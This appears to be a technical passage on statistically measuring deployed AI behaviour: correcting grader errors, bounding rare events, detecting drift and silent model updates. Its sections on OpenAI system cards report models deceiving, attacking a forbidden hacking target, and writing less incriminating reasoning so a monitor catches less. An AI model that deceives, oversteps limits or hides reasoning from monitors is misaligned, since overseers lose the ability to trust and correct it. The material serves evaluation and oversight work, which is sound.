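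Prediction-powered inference depends on the labelled sample being random, and the 1,200 conversations in the shop's confusion matrix are not a random sample, since one in six contains a misstatement. Lee and colleagues simulated this problem by holding the true accuracy at 50 per cent and varying the accuracy in the calibration set from 25 to 75 per cent. Prediction-powered inference became biased as the calibration set's accuracy moved away from the true value, while the Rogan–Gladen correction did not. The Rogan–Gladen correction is therefore safer with a non-random calibration set, as long as the grader's error rates are the same there as in live traffic.

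### Choosing which records people read

With random sampling, the staff spend most of their time reading conversations that contain no misstatements. The shop could instead have them read 300 of the 1,500 flagged conversations. If 101 of those contain misstatements, then about 505 of the 1,500 do, give or take 70. That margin is 0.07% of all conversations.

Reading the flagged conversations cannot reveal the cases the grader missed. If there are 56 missed cases among the 98,500 unflagged conversations, a random sample of 1,000 has a 57 per cent chance of containing none. Finding none would still be compatible with almost 300 missed cases. If the grader gives a score instead of a yes or no, as many do, the shop can read more of the conversations that scored just below the threshold, weighting each by one over its chance of selection, as with sampled traces. This helps find missed cases that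 scored close to the threshold. If the grader gives very low scores to every misstatement in Welsh, the shop could find the fault only by labelling conversations from the low-scoring group, and it would need to label many of them.

Weighting also requires known selection probabilities, which test sets made of hard cases do not have. OpenAI builds some of its safety tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* and the *GPT-5.2* system card both warn that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic. A model that fails 9 per cent of such a test might fail far less often in use, but nobody can use the test to calculate how much less.

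### When two systems share one calibration

A shop that reuses a calibration set on the next version of its agent can get a misleading estimate if the grader's false-alarm rate has changed. Suppose the new version misstates the policy exactly as often as the old one but writes longer replies, which raise the grader's false-alarm rate from 1.0 to 1.3 per cent. The flagged share rises from 1.5 to 1.8 per cent. Correcting that share with the old false-alarm rate gives an estimated misstatement rate of 0.90 per cent instead of 0.56, an overestimate of about 60 per cent.

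*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how wrong such estimates can be with real models. The study compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions with known answers, and used two larger models as judges. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The estimates below used Mistral Large as the judge.

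| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The correction with shared calibration was further from the truth than the raw scores, and its entire confidence interval favoured the wrong model. PPI++ put the right model ahead but estimated its lead at three times the true size.

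The cause is the denominator of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that guesses has a J of 0. The correction divides any mismatch in calibration by J, so a weak judge magnifies the mismatch. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. On the mathematics questions, the two values were higher and closer, at 0.40 and 0.52, and could have differed by chance. Shared calibration still put Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen, with an interval that excluded zero, when the true difference was only 0.3 points.

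Fiedler recommends publishing sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with confidence intervals, and weakening the claim when J is low or differs between models. Following this advice would have given clear warning in biology. It is not enough when the behaviour is rare, because J does not depend on how common the behaviour is. The refund grader has a J of 0.89, higher than any judge in Fiedler's study, but two-thirds of its flags are wrong.

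### What zero cases can establish

Suppose staff read 10,000 random conversations and find no case of the agent revealing another customer's address. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^10,000. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.03 per cent, so the shop can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than that. When a sample contains no cases, dividing 3 by the number of records gives approximately this upper limit. A limit of 0.03 per cent still allows up to 30,000 cases in 100 million conversations. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, staff would need to read about 3 million conversations without finding a case.

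That calculation assumes the readers catch every case. A grader with 50 per cent sensitivity would double the upper bound to 0.06 per cent.

The records must also be independent, and conversations with the same customer often are not. Suppose the 10,000 conversations came from 500 customers with 20 each. Statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of records per group and ρ is the correlation between records within a group. If ρ is 0.3, the divisor is 6.7, so 10,000 conversations carry about as much information as 1,500 independent ones. The bound rises from 0.03 to about 0.2 per cent. The same applies to a test set in which one scenario appears in 20 wordings.

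The bound also applies only to the kind of situation that was sampled. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier, forbidden target nearby. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made a substantial attack on the forbidden target 55.4 per cent of the time at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this does not show Astra would respect every boundary in real use, because the test involved only two planted services and one kind of task. More runs of the same test would not remove this limitation.

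### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from tests in which nothing goes wrong. A single reply shows only whether a behaviour occurred, but every query has some probability of producing it, which the paper calls the query's elicitation probability. A message that the refund agent refuses 999 times in 1,000 is riskier than one it refuses 999,999 times in a million, though if each were tried once, the agent would probably refuse both.

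Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. The method extrapolates how much these probabilities rise as the number of queries grows. Suppose the shop tests 1,000 messages that try to talk the agent into an oversized refund. The riskiest 1 in 100 each succeed with a probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 with a probability of at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The researchers found that the size of the exponent tends to shrink by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in queries. Here it shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, so it would be about 2.67 for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 and 1.78 for the riskiest 1 in 100,000. Among 100,000 messages, the shop should therefore expect the riskiest to succeed about once in 60 tries, even if no message succeeded in the test.

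The researchers fitted this line to the ten highest values in each test, after applying a transformation from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. In the main experiment, for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, a model wrote 100,000 queries asking how to make it. For several Claude models, the researchers calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer to each query. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent when they predicted 90,000 queries from 900. It was too low in 34 per cent of cases, whereas a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries was too low in 72 per cent.

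A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it can be enough to decide whether to release a model or test it further. The method also accounts for the way many small risks add up. If each of 100,000 queries had a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be 86 per cent.

This method has two serious limits. Calculating the probability of one fixed sentence is quick, but the shop needs the probability of a forbidden promise in any wording, which takes hundreds of samples per query to estimate. Jones and colleagues tried this on a smaller scale with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and in 75 per cent of cases they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to estimate such small probabilities by steering the sampling inside the model,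 and its results could be used in these forecasts. The second limit is that the method assumes future queries will resemble the tested ones. Customers who learn which excuse works will use it more often, and the forecast does not account for this change.

### Rates that OpenAI has published from real traffic

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT conversations show signs of a mental-health crisis.

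| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15 per cent of them was over a million people a week (TechBriefly, *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*, 2025). The two columns are not fully comparable because, for suicide, the user figure covers only explicit signs, while the message figure also includes implicit ones.

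OpenAI acknowledged that small differences in measurement could change the numbers significantly. It explained in a footnote that finding a useful share of the true cases means accepting some false positives, and that even a highly accurate test for a disease affecting one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones. But in the announcement, OpenAI did not report the sensitivity or specificity of the system that found these conversations, or say whether it had corrected the rates for the system's errors. The clinicians' 71 to 77 per cent agreement was about the quality of ChatGPT's replies, so it doesn't show how accurately the system found these conversations.

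At these rates, the missing numbers matter a great deal. A detector that wrongly flagged one message in 10,000 would report a rate of 0.01 per cent even if no user were ill. If each user sent 50 messages a week and was counted once any message was flagged, the same detector would wrongly flag about 0.5 per cent of users, more than three times the published figure for suicidal planning. OpenAI must therefore have a more accurate detector than this or count users more strictly. The figures are good evidence that such conversations are uncommon yet involve many people, but they cannot support a claim as precise as "1.2 million people".

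OpenAI disclosed more about deception, which it defines as a reply that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. For the *GPT-5* system card (2025), it used a monitor to check the models' reasoning text in a large set of conversations chosen to represent real traffic. The monitor flagged about 4.8 per cent of responses from the older model o3 and 2.1 per cent from gpt-5-thinking. On an internal set of labelled conversations, the monitor's precision (the share of its flags that were right) was 81 per cent and its recall (sensitivity) was 84 per cent.

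A grader's precision depends on how common the behaviour is in the set used to measure it. The refund grader's precision is 95 per cent in the shop's confusion matrix (180 of 190 flags) but 34 per cent in live traffic. Multiplying OpenAI's flagged shares by its grader's precision (0.81) and dividing by its recall (0.84) gives rates of 4.6 and 2.0 per cent. These estimates may be wrong, because deception may be more or less common in the labelled set than in live traffic. OpenAI did not give the share of deceptive conversations in its labelled set, so nobody outside the company can work out the false-alarm rate.

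The difference between the two models' rates is more robust than either rate. If the monitor has a recall of 84 per cent and no false alarms, the true rates would be 5.7 per cent for o3 and 2.5 per cent for gpt-5-thinking. They would fall to 4.6 and 1.3 per cent with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and to 3.4 and 0.1 per cent with a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent. The difference stays at about 3.3 percentage points, although the ratio changes greatly. The difference is this stable only if the monitor makes errors at the same rates on both models, an assumption that failed in Fiedler's biology test.

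### Estimating a rate before release

In 2026 OpenAI began to estimate such rates before releasing a model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations people had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each conversation off at a certain point and have the new model write the next reply. A grader then labels the replies. Because the conversations are real, the sample resembles ordinary traffic and gives the model fewer cues that it is being tested.

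AI Brief (2026) reports that the researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations and that the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction would be about 7 or 15. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the simulation also correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common 92 per cent of the time. A test made of hard cases cannot predict nearly as well. But if the same grader labels both the simulated and the real replies, many of its errors will appear in both. A close match would then show that the simulation predicts the share of replies the grader flags, but that share could still be far from the true rate.

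The method also doesn't capture how users would have responded to the new model, because it replays what they wrote to the old one. For agents, the researchers also simulate the results of tool calls. AI Brief reports a test on 120,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI.

OpenAI used this approach for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, with more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. On matched tasks, Astra received about 53 per cent fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for misaligned behaviour of severity 3 or above. OpenAI describes the overall prevalence as very low and warns that its staff's tasks differ from those of outside customers.

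The grader judged misalignment from the models' reasoning text, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in that text. The grader may therefore catch a smaller share of Astra's misbehaviour. Suppose it caught 80 per cent of Sol's cases and 60 per cent of Astra's, with few false alarms. The true reduction would then be 37 per cent instead of 53. If it still caught 80 per cent of Sol's cases, it would have to catch less than 38 per cent of Astra's for the improvement to disappear. Astra also did better in tests based on its actions, which makes so large an error less likely, but OpenAI would need to publish the share of cases the grader catches for each model to show how much of the fall is real.

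## Telling a change in behaviour from a change in use

The refund agent's error rate can rise because customers bring it harder problems, even if it handles every kind of request exactly as before. The rate can also hold steady while the agent gets worse. Engineers use "drift" for a change over time in a system's inputs, its behaviour or the relation between them. A change in a metric does not show which of these has changed.

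### Three kinds of drift

Input drift is a change in what users send. After Christmas, for example, more customers may dispute a charge and fewer may ask where a parcel is.

Concept drift is a change in the correct output for a given input. When the shop cuts its refund window from 30 days to 14, refunding a kettle bought 20 days ago becomes a mistake, even though the customer's message and the agent's response are the same as last month.

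A system change means the same input now produces a different output. The provider may have updated the model, or an engineer may have edited the harness's instructions, which is one reason to keep the environment records described earlier.

All three affect the same sum:

overall error rate = Σ (share of requests of type *i*) × (error rate on type *i*)

Input drift mainly changes the share of each type, while concept drift and system changes alter the error rates within each type. Since the dashboard shows only the total, an increase could come from any of the three.

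### More errors from the same agent

Suppose the agent makes errors on 1 per cent of order queries, 4 per cent of refund requests and 10 per cent of disputes. These rates stay fixed, but the mix of requests changes.

| Type of request | Share before | Share after | Error rate | Errors per 100,000 before | Errors per 100,000 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order queries | 80% | 60% | 1% | 800 | 600 |
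| Refunds | 15% | 25% | 4% | 600 | 1,000 |
| Disputes | 5% | 15% | 10% | 500 | 1,500 |
| All | 100% | 100% | – | 1,900 | 3,100 |

The overall error rate rises from 1.9 to 3.1 per cent, although the agent has not changed. An engineer who saw only the total might spend a week looking for a fault in the new version.

The shop can remove the effect of the mix by applying each month's error rates to the old shares. Here that gives 1.9 per cent in both months, so the change in mix explains the whole rise. If the error rate on disputes had also gone up, from 10 to 12 per cent, the overall error rate would have been 3.4 per cent, or 2.0 per cent with the old shares.

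A change in the traffic mix can also hide a real decline. Suppose the traffic later returns to 80/15/5 while the error rate on every type rises by a quarter. The total error rate still falls from 3.1 to 2.4 per cent, so the dashboard shows an improvement although the agent has become worse.

This correction can miss changes within a category. If customers start to bring more complicated disputes, the error rate on disputes will rise even though neither the mix of categories nor the agent has changed. The shop can check for a system change by running last month's stored requests through today's agent and comparing the outputs. To check for concept drift, it can mark last month's answers again under today's policy.

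### The population stability index

Banks have a standard number for the size of a shift like this one. They use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether current applicants for credit still resemble the people on whom the bank built its scoring model. If *p* is a category's old share and *q* its new share, then:

PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q / p)

For the refund agent, order queries contribute (0.60 − 0.80) × ln(0.60/0.80) = 0.058, refunds 0.10 × ln(0.25/0.15) = 0.051, and disputes 0.10 × ln(0.15/0.05) = 0.110. The total is about 0.22, and half of it comes from disputes, whose share tripled.

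The refund agent's shift counts as small or severe depending on the convention used. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the customary thresholds, under which a PSI between 0.10 and 0.25 indicates a small change and a PSI above 0.25 a substantial one. But *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, a guide from the statistical software company Minitab, treats a PSI of 0.2 as a sign that two distributions are severely different.

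Neither convention has much justification. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) points out that people use the benchmarks without considering how often they raise false alarms or miss real changes. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) adds that a fixed threshold indicates that a new model is needed too often when samples are small and not often enough when they are large.

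The refund agent shows both faults. If the shop compared two samples of 100 conversations from identical traffic, the PSI would exceed 0.10 by chance about one time in ten. With 100,000 conversations a month, it would rarely exceed 0.0001 by chance. Suppose disputes rise from 5 to 6 per cent of that traffic and order queries fall to 79 per cent. The PSI is 0.002, far below any customary threshold, yet the shop has 1,000 more disputes a month, an increase that chance cannot explain.

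The index also doesn't depend on which requests are difficult. If the traffic had moved the other way, from 60/25/15 to 80/15/5, the PSI would still have been 0.22, but errors would have fallen. The shop would do better to base its threshold on consequences, such as a change in the mix that would add half a percentage point to the error rate.

### Comparing two samples

The PSI needs categories, whereas the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two samples of a single quantity, such as the age of the purchase in each refund request. For every age, the test calculates the share of each month's requests at or below that age. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two months' shares.

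Suppose 70 per cent of last month's refund requests were for purchases no more than 14 days old, compared with 58 per cent this month, and that this is the largest gap at any age. The statistic is then 0.12. With 1,000 requests in each month, chance would produce a gap above 0.06 only 5 per cent of the time, so the mix of purchase ages has probably changed. With 100 requests in each month, that limit would be 0.19, and a gap of 0.12 could easily be due to chance.

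Text has no such natural order. For customers' messages, an engineer can use an embedding model, which turns each message into a list of numbers so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then compares average similarities:

MMD² = (similarity within month A) + (similarity within month B) − 2 × (similarity between A and B)

If the average similarity between messages is 0.62 within last month, 0.58 within this month and 0.55 across the two months, MMD² is 0.62 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.10. Two samples of the same kind of message would give a value near zero.

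To find out whether 0.10 is more than chance, the engineer runs a permutation test, which means pooling the messages, splitting them at random into two groups and recalculating the value, perhaps 999 times. If 8 of the random splits give a value at least as large as 0.10, the p-value is (8 + 1)/1,000, or 0.9 per cent.

MMD does not show what changed, and it can only detect differences that the embedding preserves. If the embedding places "within 14 days" and "within 30 days" at almost the same point, MMD will miss the policy change that matters most to the shop.

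### Catching a small, lasting change

Both tests compare two fixed periods. Engineers can monitor a daily metric with a control chart, which raises an alarm when the value leaves its usual range. Suppose staff check 500 random conversations a day and normally find errors in 1.9 per cent of them, or 9.5 a day. A common limit is three standard deviations above the average, which here means an alarm at 19 errors. If the true rate rises to 2.5 per cent, the average becomes 12.5 errors a day, and the count will reach 19 on only about one day in 20.

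A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the small excesses instead:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 11)

Here xₜ is the day's count of errors, and 11 is halfway between the normal average and the higher average the shop wants to detect. The sum tends to fall back to zero at the old rate but grows by about 1.5 a day at the new one. With an alarm at 15, the shop would detect the rise after about 10 days on average instead of 20, and would get less than one false alarm a year.

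The chart still cannot show what caused an alarm. The shift in the mix of requests shown in the table would trigger one within days, so the shop should chart each type of request separately or use error rates adjusted to the old mix.

### Two hundred metrics

A team that tests 200 metrics every day at the 1 per cent significance level should expect two false alarms a day, or 730 a year, when nothing has changed. If the metrics are independent, at least one alarm will sound on 87 per cent of days. If one metric really changes each month, only about one alarm in 60 will be genuine, and staff will soon stop reading them.

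Dividing the 1 per cent significance level by 200 reduces false alarms to about one every 100 days, but the tests then miss more small changes. The shop could instead raise an alarm only when the same metric fails on two consecutive days. If the days are independent, that would cut false alarms from two a day to one every 50 days, but delay each alarm by a day.

Testing fewer metrics also helps. The shop could set alarms on ten metrics for which a change would prompt a specific action, such as halting refunds, and keep the other 190 for finding the cause after an alarm.

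### When the right answers come late or never

The tests described so far can compare inputs and outputs without knowing which outputs are correct, but calculating an error rate requires the correct answers. Rao and colleagues cite research warning that these answers are often delayed, costly or unavailable after release. The shop may not learn that the agent wrongly refused a refund until the customer's bank reverses the charge two months later.

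Recent months look better than they were because some errors are discovered late. Suppose 40 per cent of errors come to light within 30 days and the rest within 90. A month with a true error rate of 3.1 per cent would show only 1.24 per cent after 30 days, which looks like an improvement on the previous month's final rate of 1.9 per cent. A fair comparison would use the rate the shop had found for the previous month after 30 days, which was 0.76 per cent.

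Before any correct answers arrive, the shop can forecast this month's overall error rate by applying last month's error rate for each type to this month's mix. This gives 3.1 per cent. If the actual rate turns out to be 4 per cent, the mix does not fully explain it. The forecast assumes that error rates within each type stay the same, so it can't detect a system change or concept drift.

When the correct answers aren't otherwise available, staff can produce them by labelling a small random sample each week, allowing for the errors of any grader they use. They can also write test requests with known answers and send them to the agent regularly, though they must update the answers whenever the policy changes.

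### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

A regular test can itself mislead, as *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) shows. The study compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The researchers asked each version whether 500 numbers were prime and told it to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4 to 86.8 per cent.

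Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics. The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* explained why that did not follow. All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100 per cent. The essay then tested 500 composite numbers and found that neither version of GPT-4 was really checking for divisors. The March version almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite".

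The test measured sensitivity but not specificity. A model that answers "prime" 97.6 per cent of the time, whatever the number, scores 97.6 per cent on primes and 2.4 per cent on composites. On an equal mixture it scores 50 per cent, and so does a model that answers "composite" 97.6 per cent of the time. A balanced test would have shown almost no change in ability.

The study's programming test had a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. According to the essay, the researchers did not check whether the code inside the marks was correct.

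The headline figure reported by Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured a change in GPT-4's default guess, but the change in behaviour was real and could break software that passed the model's output straight to another program. The average length of GPT-4's answers to the prime questions also fell from 821 characters to 4. The researchers were right that people who build on such services should monitor them.

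The refund agent's tests could fail in the same way. If the shop tests it only with requests it should refuse, an agent that refuses every request will pass every test. An update that made the agent refuse valid claims too would then look like an improvement.

### The bugs that Claude's evaluations missed

A provider can also degrade its own system without noticing. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three bugs that reduced the quality of Claude's responses in August and early September.

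The first bug, on 5 August, sent 0.8 per cent of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour on 31 August. A second bug, from 25 August, occasionally produced stray Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions. The third came from a compiler, the software that translates code for a chip, and sometimes made Claude exclude the most probable next word.

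Anthropic already ran benchmarks and safety evaluations and tried changes on small groups first, but it gives several reasons why these did not reveal the problem. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test's final result may still be correct. The evaluations were also noisy, and the bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read.

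Averaging alone could have hidden the routing bug. Suppose it cut the success rate on affected requests from 90 to 70 per cent. With 0.8 per cent of requests affected, the overall success rate would fall by 0.16 points, while the standard deviation due to chance in a test of 1,000 tasks is about 0.95 points. Comparing a few hundred requests from each type of server would reveal the 20-point gap, but only if each request's record included the server that handled it.

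The average also obscured how unevenly users were affected. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server, and later messages in the same conversation tended to be sent there too. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

A comparable case followed in 2026, this time in the harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour. On 16 April it added an instruction limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100.

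Anthropic had tested the length limits for several weeks without seeing a decline. Later, it removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop. The memory bug was hard to reproduce because it occurred only in stale sessions, and two unrelated experiments masked it. InfoQ (2026) also reports that the company's staff were using different builds from the public one.

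Users noticed these changes before Anthropic's evaluations detected them. According to InfoQ, one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 of her session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, and published evidence that Claude's behaviour had changed. A customer who keeps full traces can do the same analysis without the provider's help. Testing the underlying model would not have revealed the changes, because all three were in the software around it.

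### Repeating the same requests

Engineers can detect a change in the system by holding its inputs fixed. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a permanent set of requests and a fresh set that reflects new kinds of traffic. Its drift statistic is the share of requests for which two consecutive versions produce different types of outcome, such as an answer, a refusal or a referral to a person.

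Suppose the shop keeps 400 requests, and the old and new versions of the agent each refuse 100 of them. The refusal rate is unchanged at 25 per cent. If the new version pays 11 customers whom the old one refused, and refuses 11 whom the old one paid, the drift statistic is 22/400, or 5.5 per cent. *RADE* treats such changes as cases to inspect, because some may be improvements. The statistic does not count changes in wording, such as a refusal that now quotes the wrong deadline.

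The shop also needs to know how often one version disagrees with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that the later published version of the ChatGPT study reported self-disagreement rates of 2.8 and 7.0 per cent for unchanged models. If the refund agent's own rate were 5 per cent, a drift statistic of 5.5 per cent would not be evidence of an update.

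Answers to fixed requests can change even when the model does not. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to several chatbots every day before the US midterm elections. For four of the settings tested, the scores given to presidential actions 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 on average, less than the average difference of 0.67 to 0.88 from other models' scores on the same day. The chatbots could search the web, so the news may have changed their answers even if the models stayed the same. Ordinary variation between runs also accounts for part of the difference over the 25 days.

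A shop can use its fixed requests to test a model update before adopting it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic checks that block an update until somebody has reviewed any failures. This only works if the shop controls when the update arrives.

### Is the provider still serving the same model?

The name a customer uses to request a model often doesn't identify a fixed version. Providers let customers use a general name, or alias, and can redirect it to a newer version. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that DeepSeek's alias `deepseek-chat` had covered ten documented releases in 19 months. All nine providers they examined offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one in the published safety evaluation. One person scored the providers, although a co-author checked the evidence.

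A customer can still test whether the service has changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a model the letter "x" and requested one token, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. If a token's probability falls from 50 to 40 per cent, for example, its log probability falls from −0.69 to −0.92. Log probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model is unchanged, so the researchers averaged them over repeated requests and compared two periods with a permutation test.

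In laboratory trials, this method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year for one model, compared with $146 for an MMD test on longer responses. The researchers then monitored 189 services for more than four months. To avoid false alarms, they flagged a change only after a jump of at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. No provider confirmed a change, though one replied that it makes changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. Only 23 per cent of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, supplied log probabilities.

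In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detected model changes without needing log probabilities. They looked for prompts for which a model's two most likely first words are almost equally probable. With the randomness setting at zero, such a prompt produces both words over repeated requests, but a tiny change in the model can make it produce only one. They found at least one of these prompts for 78 per cent of 131 services.

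Sending one such prompt three times would be an unreliable test, because an unchanged model that gives each of two words half the time will give the same word all three times in a quarter of cases. With five prompts, the chance that this happens for every prompt is about 0.1 per cent. The researchers tested 53 services once a day for 23 days with five prompts, counted only changes that lasted at least four days, and found eight. The provider's changelog confirmed one of them, in which requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model went to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

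A provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model is harder to catch. Honest providers also alter a model's output through settings such as randomness and repetition penalties. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for this by running the advertised model locally and calculating how unlikely that model would be to produce each response. It adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch, then counts the responses that remain highly unlikely. It sets the alarm threshold by running the same procedure on the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

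When a tenth of 200 requests went to a substitute, the method detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it never detected the change, even with 400 requests. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9 per cent of the time. At that rate, a customer who ran 12 independent audits of an honest service in a year would have a 58 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

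This audit requires the model's weights, so a company that rents access to a closed model can only compare the service's current behaviour with its past behaviour. Even a perfect test for substitution would miss some changes. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) argues that ordinary operations can make an evaluation no longer apply to the service, even if the provider never swaps the model. Throughout the 2025 incident, Anthropic served the model it advertised, but some customers still got worse answers.

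## Measuring what happens inside the model

Most of the measurements described so far compare an AI system's inputs with its outputs. They can show that the refund agent refused 1,000 late requests, but not whether it compared dates or reacted to the word "late". Two agents that differ in this way could pass the same test and then treat the next customer differently.

### The argument from process

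Tate's 2019 briefing argues that testers need evidence about how an autonomous system reaches its decisions, because the system will meet far more situations than anyone can test. It adds that when a system behaves well for the right reasons, those reasons also apply in untested situations. A convincing case for the system's dependability therefore needs evidence that its perception, reasoning and planning work as intended, which good results alone will not provide.

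Test results can tell us a lot even though untested situations outnumber tested ones. If staff read 10,000 random conversations and find no leaked addresses, the upper limit of 0.03 per cent on the leak rate holds however many different conversations are possible. Sampling fails when future cases don't resemble the ones sampled. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) argues that this is normal for autonomous military systems, because nobody is likely to know the distribution to sample from. A shop can sample last month's traffic, so this is less of a problem for it until it changes its policy or starts selling in another country.

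Suppose every forbidden request in the shop's test contains the word "late". An agent that compares the purchase date with the policy scores 100 per cent, and so does an agent that refuses any message containing "late". If only 60 per cent of forbidden requests in live traffic contain the word, the second agent will pay out on the other 40 per cent. It will also refuse valid claims from customers who mention that their parcels arrived late. Someone who knew how each agent decides could predict these errors without running another test.

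Tate gives the example of PilotNet, an Nvidia neural network that steers a car from camera images. An analysis of which pixels most affected the steering showed that the road surface had almost no effect, and that the network relies on features that indicate where the road is not. A tester who knows this can start with roads that have unclear edges.

A system can reason correctly and still behave wrongly. An agent that compares dates perfectly will still pay forbidden refunds if the harness supplies an old policy. Evidence about a system's process also comes only from the cases somebody examined, and the system may use a different process in new situations. For example, an agent might compare dates in short conversations but use a cruder method in long ones.

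Tate concludes that without such evidence a convincing argument will be "difficult if not impossible". The military already relies on similar evidence for explosives. Sparrow and colleagues point out that it fields systems containing them after analysis has put the chance of a catastrophic failure below about one in a million, which no practical number of tests could establish. The analysis works because engineers understand explosives well. Nobody understands language models that well, so evidence from inside one can support a safety argument but isn't enough on its own.

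Operators can also limit harm in other ways, such as using a wrapper that blocks refunds above £200, which caps the loss on each payment whatever the model's reasons. The forum post *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough* adds that finding something interpretable inside a model does not show that the finding improves safety more than simpler checks on behaviour would. Tate's argument is therefore strongest for systems that face new situations and can make very harmful mistakes, and much weaker for a shop that can sample its traffic and reverse its errors.

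Diagnosing faults is a better reason for the shop to look inside the model. Sparrow and colleagues explain that when a machine responds wrongly, the fault may lie in what it perceived, how it reasoned, which action it selected or the sensor itself. They cite the 2018 accident in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. Investigators were still working out the cause when the paper appeared. If the refund agent refunds a 38-day-old purchase, the model may have misread the date, misapplied the policy, or understood both and issued the refund anyway. All three faults produce the same tool call, but each needs a different repair.

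### Cognitive instrumentation

The Department of Defense guidebook defines "cognitive instrumentation" as a method for gaining insight into an autonomous system's internal state and decision-making. It recommends building recorders into the system, capturing sensor readings and internal representations, displaying them so that people can see where the system is uncertain, and changing the test conditions to see how the system responds. The guidebook covers only military systems that act physically, but the same ideas apply to the refund agent.

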